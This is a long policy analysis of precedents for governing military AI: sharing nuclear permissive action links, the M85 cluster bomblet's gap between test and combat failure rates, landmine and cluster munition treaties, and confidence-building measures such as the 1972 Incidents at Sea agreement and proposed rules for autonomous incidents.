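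Formal exchanges between the laboratories began in the mid-1990s but ended after congressional investigators accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Hecker thinks that Americans exaggerate how much theft contributed to China's weapons programme, and that cooperation helped China improve its nuclear regulation and the security of its materials. He spent much of his career on such cooperation, so he is hardly neutral. Still, the 1999 dispute shows that a political scandal can easily end an exchange between engineers.

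Four cases are too few to show why sharing succeeded or failed. Russia in the 1990s was poor, and Washington feared that thieves would steal Russian warheads, so the United States had an unusually strong reason to help. Legal obstacles might have stopped the transfer to Pakistan even if the two countries' engineers had known each other well. Ding's distinction between simple and complex devices is still useful because it fits how people learn a technology. A clear description may be enough for a lock, but learning a system whose parts all affect one another usually requires working together.

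### Whether locks encourage more dangerous deployments

American officials had another reason to withhold the locks from Pakistan. They feared that greater control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025). A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles is slow to use them but also unlikely to fire one by mistake. If locks persuade its leaders that they can safely assemble the weapons and send them to units near the border, the total risk may rise. The same effect, known as risk compensation, appears in models of technology races.

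The American experience partly supports this worry. After introducing the locks, the United States kept adding nuclear weapons in Europe, reaching a peak of about 7,300 in 1971. The locks made it easier to justify keeping so many weapons on allied bases. But the build-up had begun before 1962, mainly because NATO feared the large Soviet army, so the weapons might well have gone to Europe anyway.

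The reply to this objection is that rivals often adopt dangerous postures whether or not anyone helps them, and Pakistan's later behaviour supports it. In 2011 Pakistan tested a short-range missile meant for nuclear use on the battlefield, although the United States had not supplied the locks. Pakistan says it has developed its own codes and controls. Refusing to share therefore didn't keep Pakistan from a riskier posture, and could have left its weapons less secure until its own controls matured. It is impossible to know whether American locks would have made the posture riskier still.

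The models of technology races suggest that sharing safety technology is safer when a rival has already deployed the dangerous weapon than when fear of accidents is keeping the rival from deploying it.

### Looking for an AI counterpart

Three properties made the permissive action link unusually easy to share. It was separate from the explosive part of the weapon, so it did not make the weapon more powerful. A short description conveyed most of the idea. Governments also had a selfish reason to want it, because leaders do not want a subordinate officer to be able to start a nuclear war without authorization.

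Many AI safety methods can also increase military capability. RAND points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can make the model follow whatever values its trainers choose. It can also make a military planning assistant more obedient and useful. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be used to train a model to help with them. Research on the internal workings of neural networks has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help a country short of advanced chips.

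Sharing safety data for weapon software can also give the recipient a military advantage. Suppose American engineers gave China 10,000 photographs in which their classifiers mistook farm vehicles for missile launchers. Chinese engineers could use the photographs to stop their own software from making the same mistakes, which might save farmers' lives. They could also use them to train the software to find real launchers more reliably, or to learn how to disguise their own vehicles from American drones.

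The nearest equivalent to the nuclear devices would control when a weapon may attack without changing how it aims. A drone could require a coded authorisation before take-off. Its software could then keep the warhead unarmed unless the drone was inside a chosen area and time window, much as an environmental sensing device keeps a nuclear weapon unarmed until it detects the conditions of a real delivery. When the time ran out, the drone would land or disable its warhead. None of these controls needs machine learning or improves target recognition.

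| Method | Danger it could reduce | What else a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code required before launch | Use by thieves or disobedient troops | Confidence to distribute more weapons |
| Limits on area and time | Attacks outside the planned mission | Confidence to use drones in more places |
| Test photographs of known failures | Misidentified targets | Better targeting and better camouflage |
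| Training from human feedback | Models that ignore their instructions | More useful military assistants |
| Analysis of a network's internal parts | Hidden faults | More efficient AI designs |
| Procedures for reporting incidents | Repeated accidents | Some insight into the other side's weaknesses |

RAND's argument covers the training and internal analysis methods in the table, while the entries on codes and limits are inferences from how such devices would work. These simple devices look easiest to share, but they are also the least able to prevent the errors that most worry people about military AI, such as a drone attacking a tractor by mistake even though it has the right code and is within its area and time limits.

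A lock on a drone would also be easier to defeat than one in a warhead. Soldiers who capture a cheap drone can replace its control board and keep the motors and explosive. A nuclear weapon needs its code only once, before launch, but a drone that needed permission before each attack could not attack under heavy jamming. Its owner would then be tempted to remove the requirement. Authorising attacks before take-off avoids that problem, but nobody can withdraw the authorisation if the situation changes and the radio link is lost.

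RAND recommends starting with less technical subjects, including risk management and incident reporting. China may have useful experience to share, since all three Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined required some form of incident reporting. The proposal avoids giving away algorithms, but it also loses much of the appeal of the nuclear precedent, because a shared reporting form makes a weapon safer only if somebody uses the reports to change the weapon.

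There is a good argument for sharing more. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, though it thinks that even a few months' lead could matter. Scientists have also published a great deal of AI safety research openly, including the basic method of training from human feedback. Governments can't withhold ideas that are already published, but they can withhold the practical knowledge of how to apply them to a particular weapon. Ding's cases suggest that sharing this knowledge would require trusted exchanges.

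### What American and Chinese officials had achieved by 2026

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That prospect makes the talks easier to justify in Washington, but it also gives Chinese engineers a reason to say little.

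China's commerce ministry said the first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents, another AI dialogue in November and a planned memorandum on military crisis communications (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

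The plan closest to sharing safety technology came from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December there appeared to be no public account of either government giving the other a testing method, or of any exchange about weapon software.

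Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI should have at least "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports his remarks, mentions no joint text. Meanwhile, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

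A commitment to keep humans involved in major military actions could have large gaps. A single drone selecting a truck as its target may not count as major, and a hurried approval could count as human involvement. Engineers could make the commitment more specific by agreeing on what a reviewer must see, or how a weapon should behave when it loses contact. The two sides could discuss these questions without revealing their target-recognition software.

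The relationships that support such work have weakened. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how experts at Stanford University worked with Chinese nuclear specialists between 2014 and 2020 on problems such as protecting nuclear and radiological materials from terrorists. A nuclear security centre that the Chinese and American governments opened outside Beijing in 2016 still operates, but strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation (NTI, 2026). NTI helped bring experts from both countries to the centre for an unofficial dialogue in July 2026. Chinese and American engineers who work on military AI have no publicly known exchange comparable to the one that American and Russian weapons laboratories built in the 1990s.

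## Engineering standards and bans for cluster munitions and landmines

Cluster munitions and landmines kill civilians long after a battle, when somebody disturbs explosives that soldiers left behind. Engineers developed devices to destroy or disable these leftovers automatically. Some states wanted treaties that required such devices, and others wanted to ban the weapons. The devices helped, but one of the best did far worse in war than in tests. The bans ended nearly all use by the states that joined them, but several of the states most likely to use these weapons never joined.

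### A bomblet designed to destroy itself

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some, called duds, land without exploding. A child can easily pick one up, and it may explode years later.

Israel Military Industries designed the M85 bomblet to leave fewer duds. One artillery shell typically holds 49. As a bomblet falls, a ribbon catches the air and unscrews the firing pin, which lets a slide move the detonator into place. This arms the bomblet and lights a delay that burns for 15 seconds. The bomblet should explode when it hits the ground. If it doesn't, the delay should set it off about six seconds later.

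This back-up shares much of its machinery with the main fuze. Both need the same detonator, and if the ribbon tangles, the slide doesn't move and neither can work. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) count at least 20 things that can go wrong before the bomblet is armed.

By 2007 more than 90 states were discussing a treaty on cluster munitions in talks that Norway had started. Few defended older bomblets without a self-destruct device, so the argument was about the newer ones. Britain proposed banning only bomblets that lacked a fail-safe mechanism. Some governments wanted to allow any type with a failure rate below a limit such as 1 per cent. The M85 was the test case because experts widely regarded it as the most reliable bomblet available.

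### The M85 on the range and in Lebanon

When the British army fired about 103,000 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, its commanders assumed that 0.74 per cent would fail. That figure matches the acceptance tests described in Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*. It was thin evidence for a rate below 1 per cent, since a bomblet that failed exactly 1 per cent of the time would do as well in about one such test in ten. Later tests in Norway gave higher rates, and the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah gave a much higher one:

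| Where the bomblets fell | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British acceptance tests | 2,940 | 22 | 0.7% |
| Norwegian range, British stock, 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian range, Norwegian stock, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Three sites in southern Lebanon, 2006 | 392 | 42 | 10.7% |

In Lebanon, King and colleagues relied on a clearance team to search the ground and count the duds. They worked out the number of shells from empty casings and other parts, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. They left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered the M85's apparent failure rate. At one site, this removed 43 of the 49 duds from the count.

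The three sites are a small, skewed sample. People reported a site only if they found duds there, so a place where every bomblet had exploded could not be included. Another clearance group estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent elsewhere after a quick search, though it expected a full search to find more. The average for the whole war could therefore be below 10 per cent. But the skew can't explain these results if the true rate was 1 per cent. If each bomblet independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of finding 19 or more duds among the 196 bomblets at the largest site would be less than one in a trillion.

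### Why the tests missed the problem

The Norwegian range is flat and covered with hard gravel, and nearly every bomblet that armed there exploded on impact. The self-destruct device, the bomblet's main safety feature, was therefore rarely needed. In 2006 only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets armed and then failed to explode on landing, so the device was tested on very few of them. It destroyed 26 of the 35 and failed to destroy the other nine. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.4 per cent instead of 1.1.

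About half of the duds in Lebanon were armed, so roughly 5 per cent of all the bomblets there had armed and then failed twice, compared with 0.1 per cent on the range. These failures, which the back-up was supposed to prevent, were therefore about fifty times as common in Lebanon as on the range, while failures to arm were about five times as common.

King and colleagues found several likely causes of the gap between the test results and the failure rate in Lebanon. A larger firing charge makes a shell spin faster, and the bomblets can then damage one another's fuzes as they leave the shell. In the 2006 tests, the failure rate was 0.9 per cent with the smaller charge and 1.5 per cent with the larger, and Israel may have used an even larger one. The bomblets in Lebanon were also about 16 years old, twice the age of those in the Norwegian tests. Burning delays deteriorate with age, but King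 and colleagues doubt that this mattered much here. Conditions in Lebanon were otherwise favourable, with mostly hard ground and trained gunners who were not under fire. Because the study doesn't fully explain the gap, an army could not have corrected its test results in advance.

The definition of failure also made the M85 look safer. Its manufacturer advertised a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which counted only duds that had armed. Norwegian scientists put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected no explosions, but 18 of the duds went off. Germany's 2007 draft treaty text used a similar definition, so it could have permitted a bomblet that failed 10 per cent of the time if only a tenth of its duds were armed.

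### Why even 1 per cent would have left 40,000 duds

Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon, according to Israeli media reports cited by the local clearance centre. The centre thought about a quarter had failed. Most were older American types, not M85s.

| Failure rate | Duds from 4 million bomblets |
|---|---|
| 1%, the proposed limit | 40,000 |
| 10%, roughly the M85's rate at the sites studied | 400,000 |
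| 25%, the estimate for all types used | 1,000,000 |

By the same arithmetic, a true failure rate of 1 per cent would have prevented 96 per cent of the duds, a large gain if the alternative is unrestricted use. King and colleagues accept that the M85 failed much less often than the older bomblets, though they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the self-destruct device. Their case against a 1 per cent limit is that no known bomblet would meet it in combat, that nobody could check compliance, and that armies fire these weapons in enormous numbers.

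Norwegian People's Aid, a clearance organisation that re-released *M85* in 2025, compares two versions of an American missile to show how the number of bomblets affects the number of duds. If both versions had a failure rate of 10 per cent, 500 missiles with a single warhead would leave 50 duds, while 500 cluster missiles, each carrying 950 bomblets, would leave 47,500.

A low advertised dud rate may also lead an army to fire more bomblets, which would be another case of risk compensation. Human Rights Watch reported after the Iraq war that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces into taking less care with the M85 bomblet. That is one organisation's judgement, and nobody measured how British forces would have used an older bomblet.

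### How the evidence reached the 2008 treaty

Norway had believed the low figures. It owned 53,000 cluster shells, 40 per cent of its artillery ammunition, and in 2004 it announced a national limit of 1 per cent. After the press reported the 2005 results, the defence minister ordered new tests, and Norway suspended use of the shells. Its foreign ministry also paid for the M85 study, published in December 2007, five months before the final negotiations in Dublin.

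The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted on 30 May 2008, bans the M85 along with the older types. Østern (2025) says in *M85 study revisited* that the study informed the negotiations, but as a co-author she is not a neutral judge of its influence. Norway's change of policy is stronger evidence that the test results mattered, because the government gave up a large part of its ammunition.

The treaty still exempts munitions that have fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The M85 shell, with 49 bomblets of about 300 grams each, fails the number and weight requirements.

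These conditions are much easier to enforce than a failure rate, because an inspector can count submunitions and weigh them. They also directly limit the number of submunitions. Germany's SMArt 155 shell meets the conditions. It releases two submunitions that scan the ground for a vehicle and fire at it without further human action, so it also meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. The treaty's conditions reduce the danger from duds but permit a simple kind of autonomous weapon.

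### American standards outside the cluster munition ban

The United States stayed out of the talks. In May 2008, a State Department official said the country preferred "technological fixes" to a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019). A month later the Pentagon ruled that any cluster munition it used after 2018 must leave less than 1 per cent of its bomblets unexploded, with no exceptions.

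The Pentagon dropped that rule in November 2017, about a year before it would have taken full effect. Commanders may now use older munitions in extreme situations until enough replacements exist. The Pentagon cited stronger adversaries and a shortage of money for replacements, and officials also mentioned a possible war with North Korea. These may have been good military reasons, but the decision also shows that a standard one government sets for itself is weak, because the government can abandon it without breaking a promise to anyone.

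Since 2009, American export law has limited the failure rate of bomblets to 1 per cent, but it counts only failures "after arming". By that measure, the M85's failure rate was about 0.1 per cent in the 2006 Norwegian tests. The law also requires bomblets to meet the limit wherever forces intend to use them, which a test on gravel can't establish. President Biden waived the limit in 2023 to send Ukraine older bomblets without self-destruct devices. In December 2025 the United States and Russia were the only countries to vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting the ban on cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026*.

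Israel has also reversed course, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In 2020 it announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but it has since agreed to a three-year contract to supply them to the United States.

The best argument for an international standard is that countries like these might have joined it. In 2011, members of the CCW, the convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, considered a weaker agreement that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States said this would cover more than 100 million of its own bomblets. Many supporters of the 2008 ban opposed the draft because they feared it would make newer bomblets seem acceptable, and the talks failed. Nobody can now know whether they were right, because that depends on how many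 old bomblets the agreement would have removed and how many new ones it would have encouraged.

### What the cluster munition ban changed

The ban has 112 full members. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. Handicap International reports that 42 members have destroyed 179 million submunitions and that none has declared stocks left to destroy.

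The absence of use by members overstates the treaty's effect, since many of them would never have used cluster munitions anyway. Britain is a more informative case because it fired the M85 in 2003, then joined the ban and destroyed its stockpile. The destruction of 179 million submunitions is also hard to explain without the treaty, although armies would have retired some of them because of age.

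Eighteen countries outside the treaty still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Human Rights Watch lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties and unexploded bomblets caused 117. Perfect self-destruct devices would have prevented only about 11 per cent of that year's recorded casualties, although duds from current wars will go on killing people for years.

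### Landmines that switch themselves off

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. In 1996, CCW members tightened the treaty's rules on mines through Amended Protocol II. The strictest rules apply to antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, because nobody can record exactly where each one lands.

Every scattered mine must have a self-destruct device and, as a back-up, must self-deactivate when a part it depends on, usually a battery, runs out. No more than 10 per cent of the mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If the two devices fail independently and 10 per cent of the mines fail to self-destruct, self-deactivation must disable 99 per cent of those that remain. Hand-laid mines need neither device if the army marks, fences and monitors the minefield.

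Self-deactivation is a better back-up than the burning delay in an M85, because a dead battery makes the mine inactive without any other part having to work. But in combat these mines, too, failed more often than claimed. The Pentagon claimed that about 1 in 10,000 of its self-destructing mines would fail. It scattered roughly 118,000 in the 1991 Gulf War, so about a dozen should have been duds. GAO reported in 2002 that a contractor had found well over a thousand duds in just one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors. Many may no longer have worked as mines, but clearance teams had to treat every one as live.

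Campaigners wanted a ban partly because even a mine that always switches itself off can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer while it is active, and partly because negotiations under the CCW's consensus rule had achieved so little. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the convention in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months and sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it.

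| | Amended Protocol II | Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines | Allowed if they switch themselves off or stay inside a guarded fence | Banned |
| United States, Russia and China | All joined | None joined |
| Evidence of a violation | Failure rates over 30 and 120 days, or an unguarded minefield | Any production, transfer or use, or a stockpile kept past the deadline |

The great powers accepted the standard, but it has not kept mines out of their wars. Russia and Ukraine both belong to Amended Protocol II, and both have used antipersonnel mines since 2022. Mines and other unexploded weapons may contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine.

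### How much the mine ban achieved

According to Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, but only about a dozen still did by the early 2020s. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. By 2025 they had risen to 6,929, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

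The treaty deserves most credit for the destroyed stockpiles, because it gave members four years to destroy them. Its effect on casualties is harder to separate from that of other causes. Wars ended in heavily mined countries such as Angola, and donors paid for clearance partly because the campaign had drawn attention to the problem. Based on figures in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), just over half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

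The ban may also have restrained countries outside it. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in a 2017 book that the ban changed American behaviour. In the three decades after the Gulf War, American forces are known to have used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. But they spent much of that time patrolling Iraq and Afghanistan, where scattered mines would have endangered their own troops.

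American policy on antipersonnel mines has changed with the president. Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, and Trump allowed self-destructing mines anywhere in 2020. Biden restored the Korean limit in 2022 but sent Ukraine battery-powered mines in 2024. The Washington Post reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had ordered an end to the Korean limit.

### Why European states are leaving

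Since late 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty, which still has 162 members. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they cited the "security situation in our region". They argue that the treaty stops them from slowing an invasion with mines while leaving the likely invader free to use them. Members must give six months' notice to leave, and a state at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore couldn't leave and instead announced a "suspension", which the treaty doesn't allow.

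A promise of safer technology can help a government leave a treaty as well as avoid joining one. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munition convention. In its official notice, it gave as one reason that "significant advancements" in cluster munitions had reduced the danger to civilians, and said it would buy types with better safety and self-destruct features. Østern, of Norwegian People's Aid, replies that no such munition exists or is on the way. Her organisation campaigns for the ban, so its view is not neutral, but the same claim was made for the M85, which did not live up to it in Lebanon.

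These withdrawals show that bans can also fail under pressure, though less easily than national standards. The Pentagon needed only a memo to drop its 1 per cent rule, whereas the five European governments had to take a public decision and wait six months to withdraw.

### Lessons for military AI, and where the comparison fails

The M85 was a small mechanical device that engineers could take apart, but its failure rate was about ten times as high at the Lebanese sites as in the largest Norwegian test. There is no reason to expect a smaller gap between tests and combat for software that must interpret scenes an enemy is trying to disguise. Human review of an AI system's targets could fail as the M85's self-destruct device did. The reviewing officer is also a back-up, and a trial in which the software is nearly always right will hardly test that officer. The officer and the software may also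 share a weak point, as the M85's two fuzes shared a detonator.

Quantity matters as much for AI weapons as for bomblets, so limiting the error rate alone would not be enough. The 2008 treaty's technical exemption suggests a better model, because it limits the number of submunitions and requires safety features. A rule on autonomous weapons could limit how many targets one weapon may attack after launch. The drafters would also have to define "error" carefully, or governments could adopt a definition that excludes inconvenient errors, as the "hazardous dud rate" did.

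The comparison fails for measuring errors in war. King and colleagues could calculate a failure rate without Israel's help because each shell held 49 bomblets and the duds stayed on the ground. Outsiders can't do the same for a targeting program, because most of the necessary records are available only to the army.

Software also changes much faster than ammunition. The bomblets Israel fired in 2006 were ones it had made in 1990, so the study's findings applied to every M85 of that type still in storage. An army could answer a similar study of its targeting software by saying it had already replaced the version studied. That might be true, and the new version might be better, so relying only on current error rates weakens the case for a ban.

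## Transparency and confidence-building without binding limits

States that refuse to give up a weapon may still agree to announce where it will operate, how it will behave and whom to call when it goes wrong. These confidence-building measures address the risk that one side will mistake the other's malfunction for an attack, which engineers can reduce but not eliminate. A 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies suggests that they can work when the rules are specific and both sides want to avoid accidents. Most of what states have agreed about military AI is much vaguer.

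### An unmanned boat opens fire

Suppose country A keeps 20 armed, unmanned boats in a strait that country B also claims. One night during a political crisis, jamming cuts a boat off from its operators and corrupts its navigation. It drifts eight kilometres out of its patrol area towards one of B's frigates, which fires a warning flare. The boat's software classifies the flare as a missile, and the boat shoots back, killing two sailors.

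If the two countries have no arrangements for this, the frigate's captain doesn't know where the boats are supposed to patrol, so can't tell that this one is lost. The captain sinks it and reports an attack. B's admirals must decide what to do about the other 19 boats, which might open fire at any moment. A's headquarters know only that they lost contact with a boat and then heard that B had sunk it, so they may think B struck first. If B sends aircraft to destroy the remaining boats, A will probably conclude that a war has begun.

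Confidence-building measures could interrupt this sequence at several points. If A announced the patrol area three days earlier, the captain can see that the boat has left it. The two navies may also have agreed that an unmanned boat must stop and show a particular light when it loses contact, and that other ships must stay three kilometres away and not fire towards it. If both sides follow these rules, nobody gets hurt. If the boat keeps moving, B's fleet headquarters can phone A's, which confirms that it has lost control and agrees to let B disable the boat. If the boat shoots before anyone calls, A can at least explain within minutes. Weeks later, A can tell B what caused the software error, and B can check its own boats for the same fault.

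The explanation helps only if B believes it. Suppose B's commanders initially think an attack and a malfunction equally likely. A state whose boat had malfunctioned would certainly say so, but 80 per cent of attackers might claim the same to gain time. The claim therefore lowers the probability of an attack only from 50 to 44 per cent. Now suppose A also orders its other boats back to port, where B can watch them arrive. If 90 per cent of innocent states would do this but only 10 per cent of attackers would, the probability of an attack falls to about 8 per cent. A hotline is most useful when the caller can back up the message with a visible action that an attacker would be reluctant to take.

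Past incidents show how each measure can fail. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia of a planned research rocket launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, and aides brought President Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that it was not told immediately, and India took two days to explain publicly. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. None of these incidents led to fighting, but all three happened outside a military crisis.

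### The rules of the 1972 agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, aimed guns at each other and got in the way of aircraft landing on carriers. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes of the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. The United States had proposed talks that spring. The Soviet Union accepted in late 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

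Under the rules described in Pedrozo (2012), *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, ships had to stay well clear of each other, and ships on surveillance could not endanger the ship they were watching. Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists adds that the two sides normally gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, sent complaints through naval attachés and met every year to review what had happened.

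The navies also developed a code of short signals so that captains without a common language could make their intentions clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009) gives examples from a later American manual. "UY2" meant that a ship was preparing for missile exercises, and "ZL3" meant that it had received a signal but not understood it.

The agreement was legally binding, unlike most measures now proposed for AI, but it regulated conduct and did not limit what either navy could build. It also set no minimum distances. Soviet negotiators wanted them, but American negotiators insisted on general standards of good seamanship.

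### Whether the agreement reduced incidents

Incidents are usually said to have fallen from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes this figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and there appears to be no published list of incidents supporting it. A fall that large is too big to be chance if the incidents were independent, but it could reflect fewer encounters between the fleets or a change in what officers reported.

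The number of incidents could also have fallen without an agreement, as it had before. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, notes a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969, before the two sides had begun talks. Incidents rose again in 1970 after a Soviet exercise with more than 200 ships. Anyone comparing one year before the agreement with one year after it could easily mistake such a swing for a lasting effect.

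Alternatively, the agreement and the safer conduct at sea may have had the same causes. By 1972, both governments feared that a collision might escalate, and their relations were improving. Both also ran similar surveillance missions that the other could harass. These motives might have led the two navies to behave better even without the agreement.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from the period after relations soured. In April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States alleged that Soviet forces had committed eight violations against an American ship in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that American officials considered postponing the annual review, then went to Moscow because the review was the agreed place to complain. In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman,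 said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

A harder case came later in 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment ended. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports an American delegate's explanation that the Soviet navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. That plausibly explains why the agreement worked, but the motive was rather specific to the Soviet navy.

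The agreement did not end dangerous behaviour. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, argues in a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* that it changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ships that were testing Soviet territorial claims in the Black Sea, a dispute that the high-seas rules did not settle. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, although the annual reviews were still taking place a year later.

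The agreement probably reduced incidents, because navies changed specific practices after complaints about them, even when relations were bad. Nobody can say how much of the fall from 100 to 40 incidents it explains.

Similar arrangements between the United States and China have achieved less. The two countries set up regular maritime consultations in 1998, but a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the 1998 text borrowed many provisions from the 1972 agreement but left out the signalling system. INSS gives the more basic reason that China deliberately tolerated some risk of collision because it might persuade the United States to stop surveillance near the Chinese coast. Rules against accidents do little when one side finds the risk of an accident useful. Most of the Chinese harassment between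 2005 and 2009 came from fisheries and oceanographic agencies, which an agreement between navies would not have covered. Drones could widen that gap, since a coast guard or a militia can operate them too.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). States would agree on how unmanned ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces. They would also share information about deployments in disputed areas, consult through military channels and perhaps run a hotline for incidents in progress. Related ideas include keeping autonomous systems out of some areas and marking the systems with lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous they are.

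The proposal is attractive because other states could observe compliance without inspecting any software. For example, a frigate's radar can show whether an unmanned boat stayed at least three kilometres away. Markings are less reliable, because a state can paint anything on a hull, and a boat may switch between remote control and autonomy during a patrol.

Software would need more exact rules than sailors do, because a programmer has to enter a distance where a captain can interpret "well clear". Negotiators would therefore have to agree on distances that the 1972 agreement left unspecified. This is easier now that ships can measure distances precisely with radar and satellite navigation. Russia might welcome such figures, since a Russian parliamentarian and former fleet commander complained in 2016 that the agreement lacked them, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

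Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that autonomous systems could follow a "shoot-second" rule and fire only if fired upon. This would prevent an exchange only if each side's software reliably recognised an attack. In the invented example, the boat was following the rule when it mistook a flare for a missile. If B had had an unmanned boat beside the frigate, that boat would have returned fire, and both boats would have been following the rule. A requirement to retreat before returning fire would be safer for boats with no crew to protect.

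States must also be able to follow the rules in wartime without putting their forces at too much risk. Horowitz and Scharre recall that older rules required warships to stop merchant ships and ensure their crews' safety before sinking the ships. Submarines that surfaced to do this exposed themselves to attack, and the rules collapsed in the First World War. A rule that unmanned boats must stop whenever they lose contact has a similar weakness, because an enemy could immobilise a whole fleet by jamming its communications. Such a rule is more realistic for peacetime patrols than for war.

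No state had adopted the proposal by late 2026, and it has received little funding. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS, a think tank, to explore the idea. One participant at the resulting workshop thought that people had spent more hours on confidence-building for autonomous systems that day than in all previous years. CNAS followed up with *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), which applies the approach to unmanned systems in the Indo-Pacific.

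### Sharing reports of what went wrong

Incident sharing has a nuclear precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. That threshold was easy to recognise, but military AI has no equivalent, since a targeting program may make dozens of harmless mistakes a day. States would have to agree on a trigger for notification that each can recognise, such as any shot no commander intended or any unmanned system that crosses a border.

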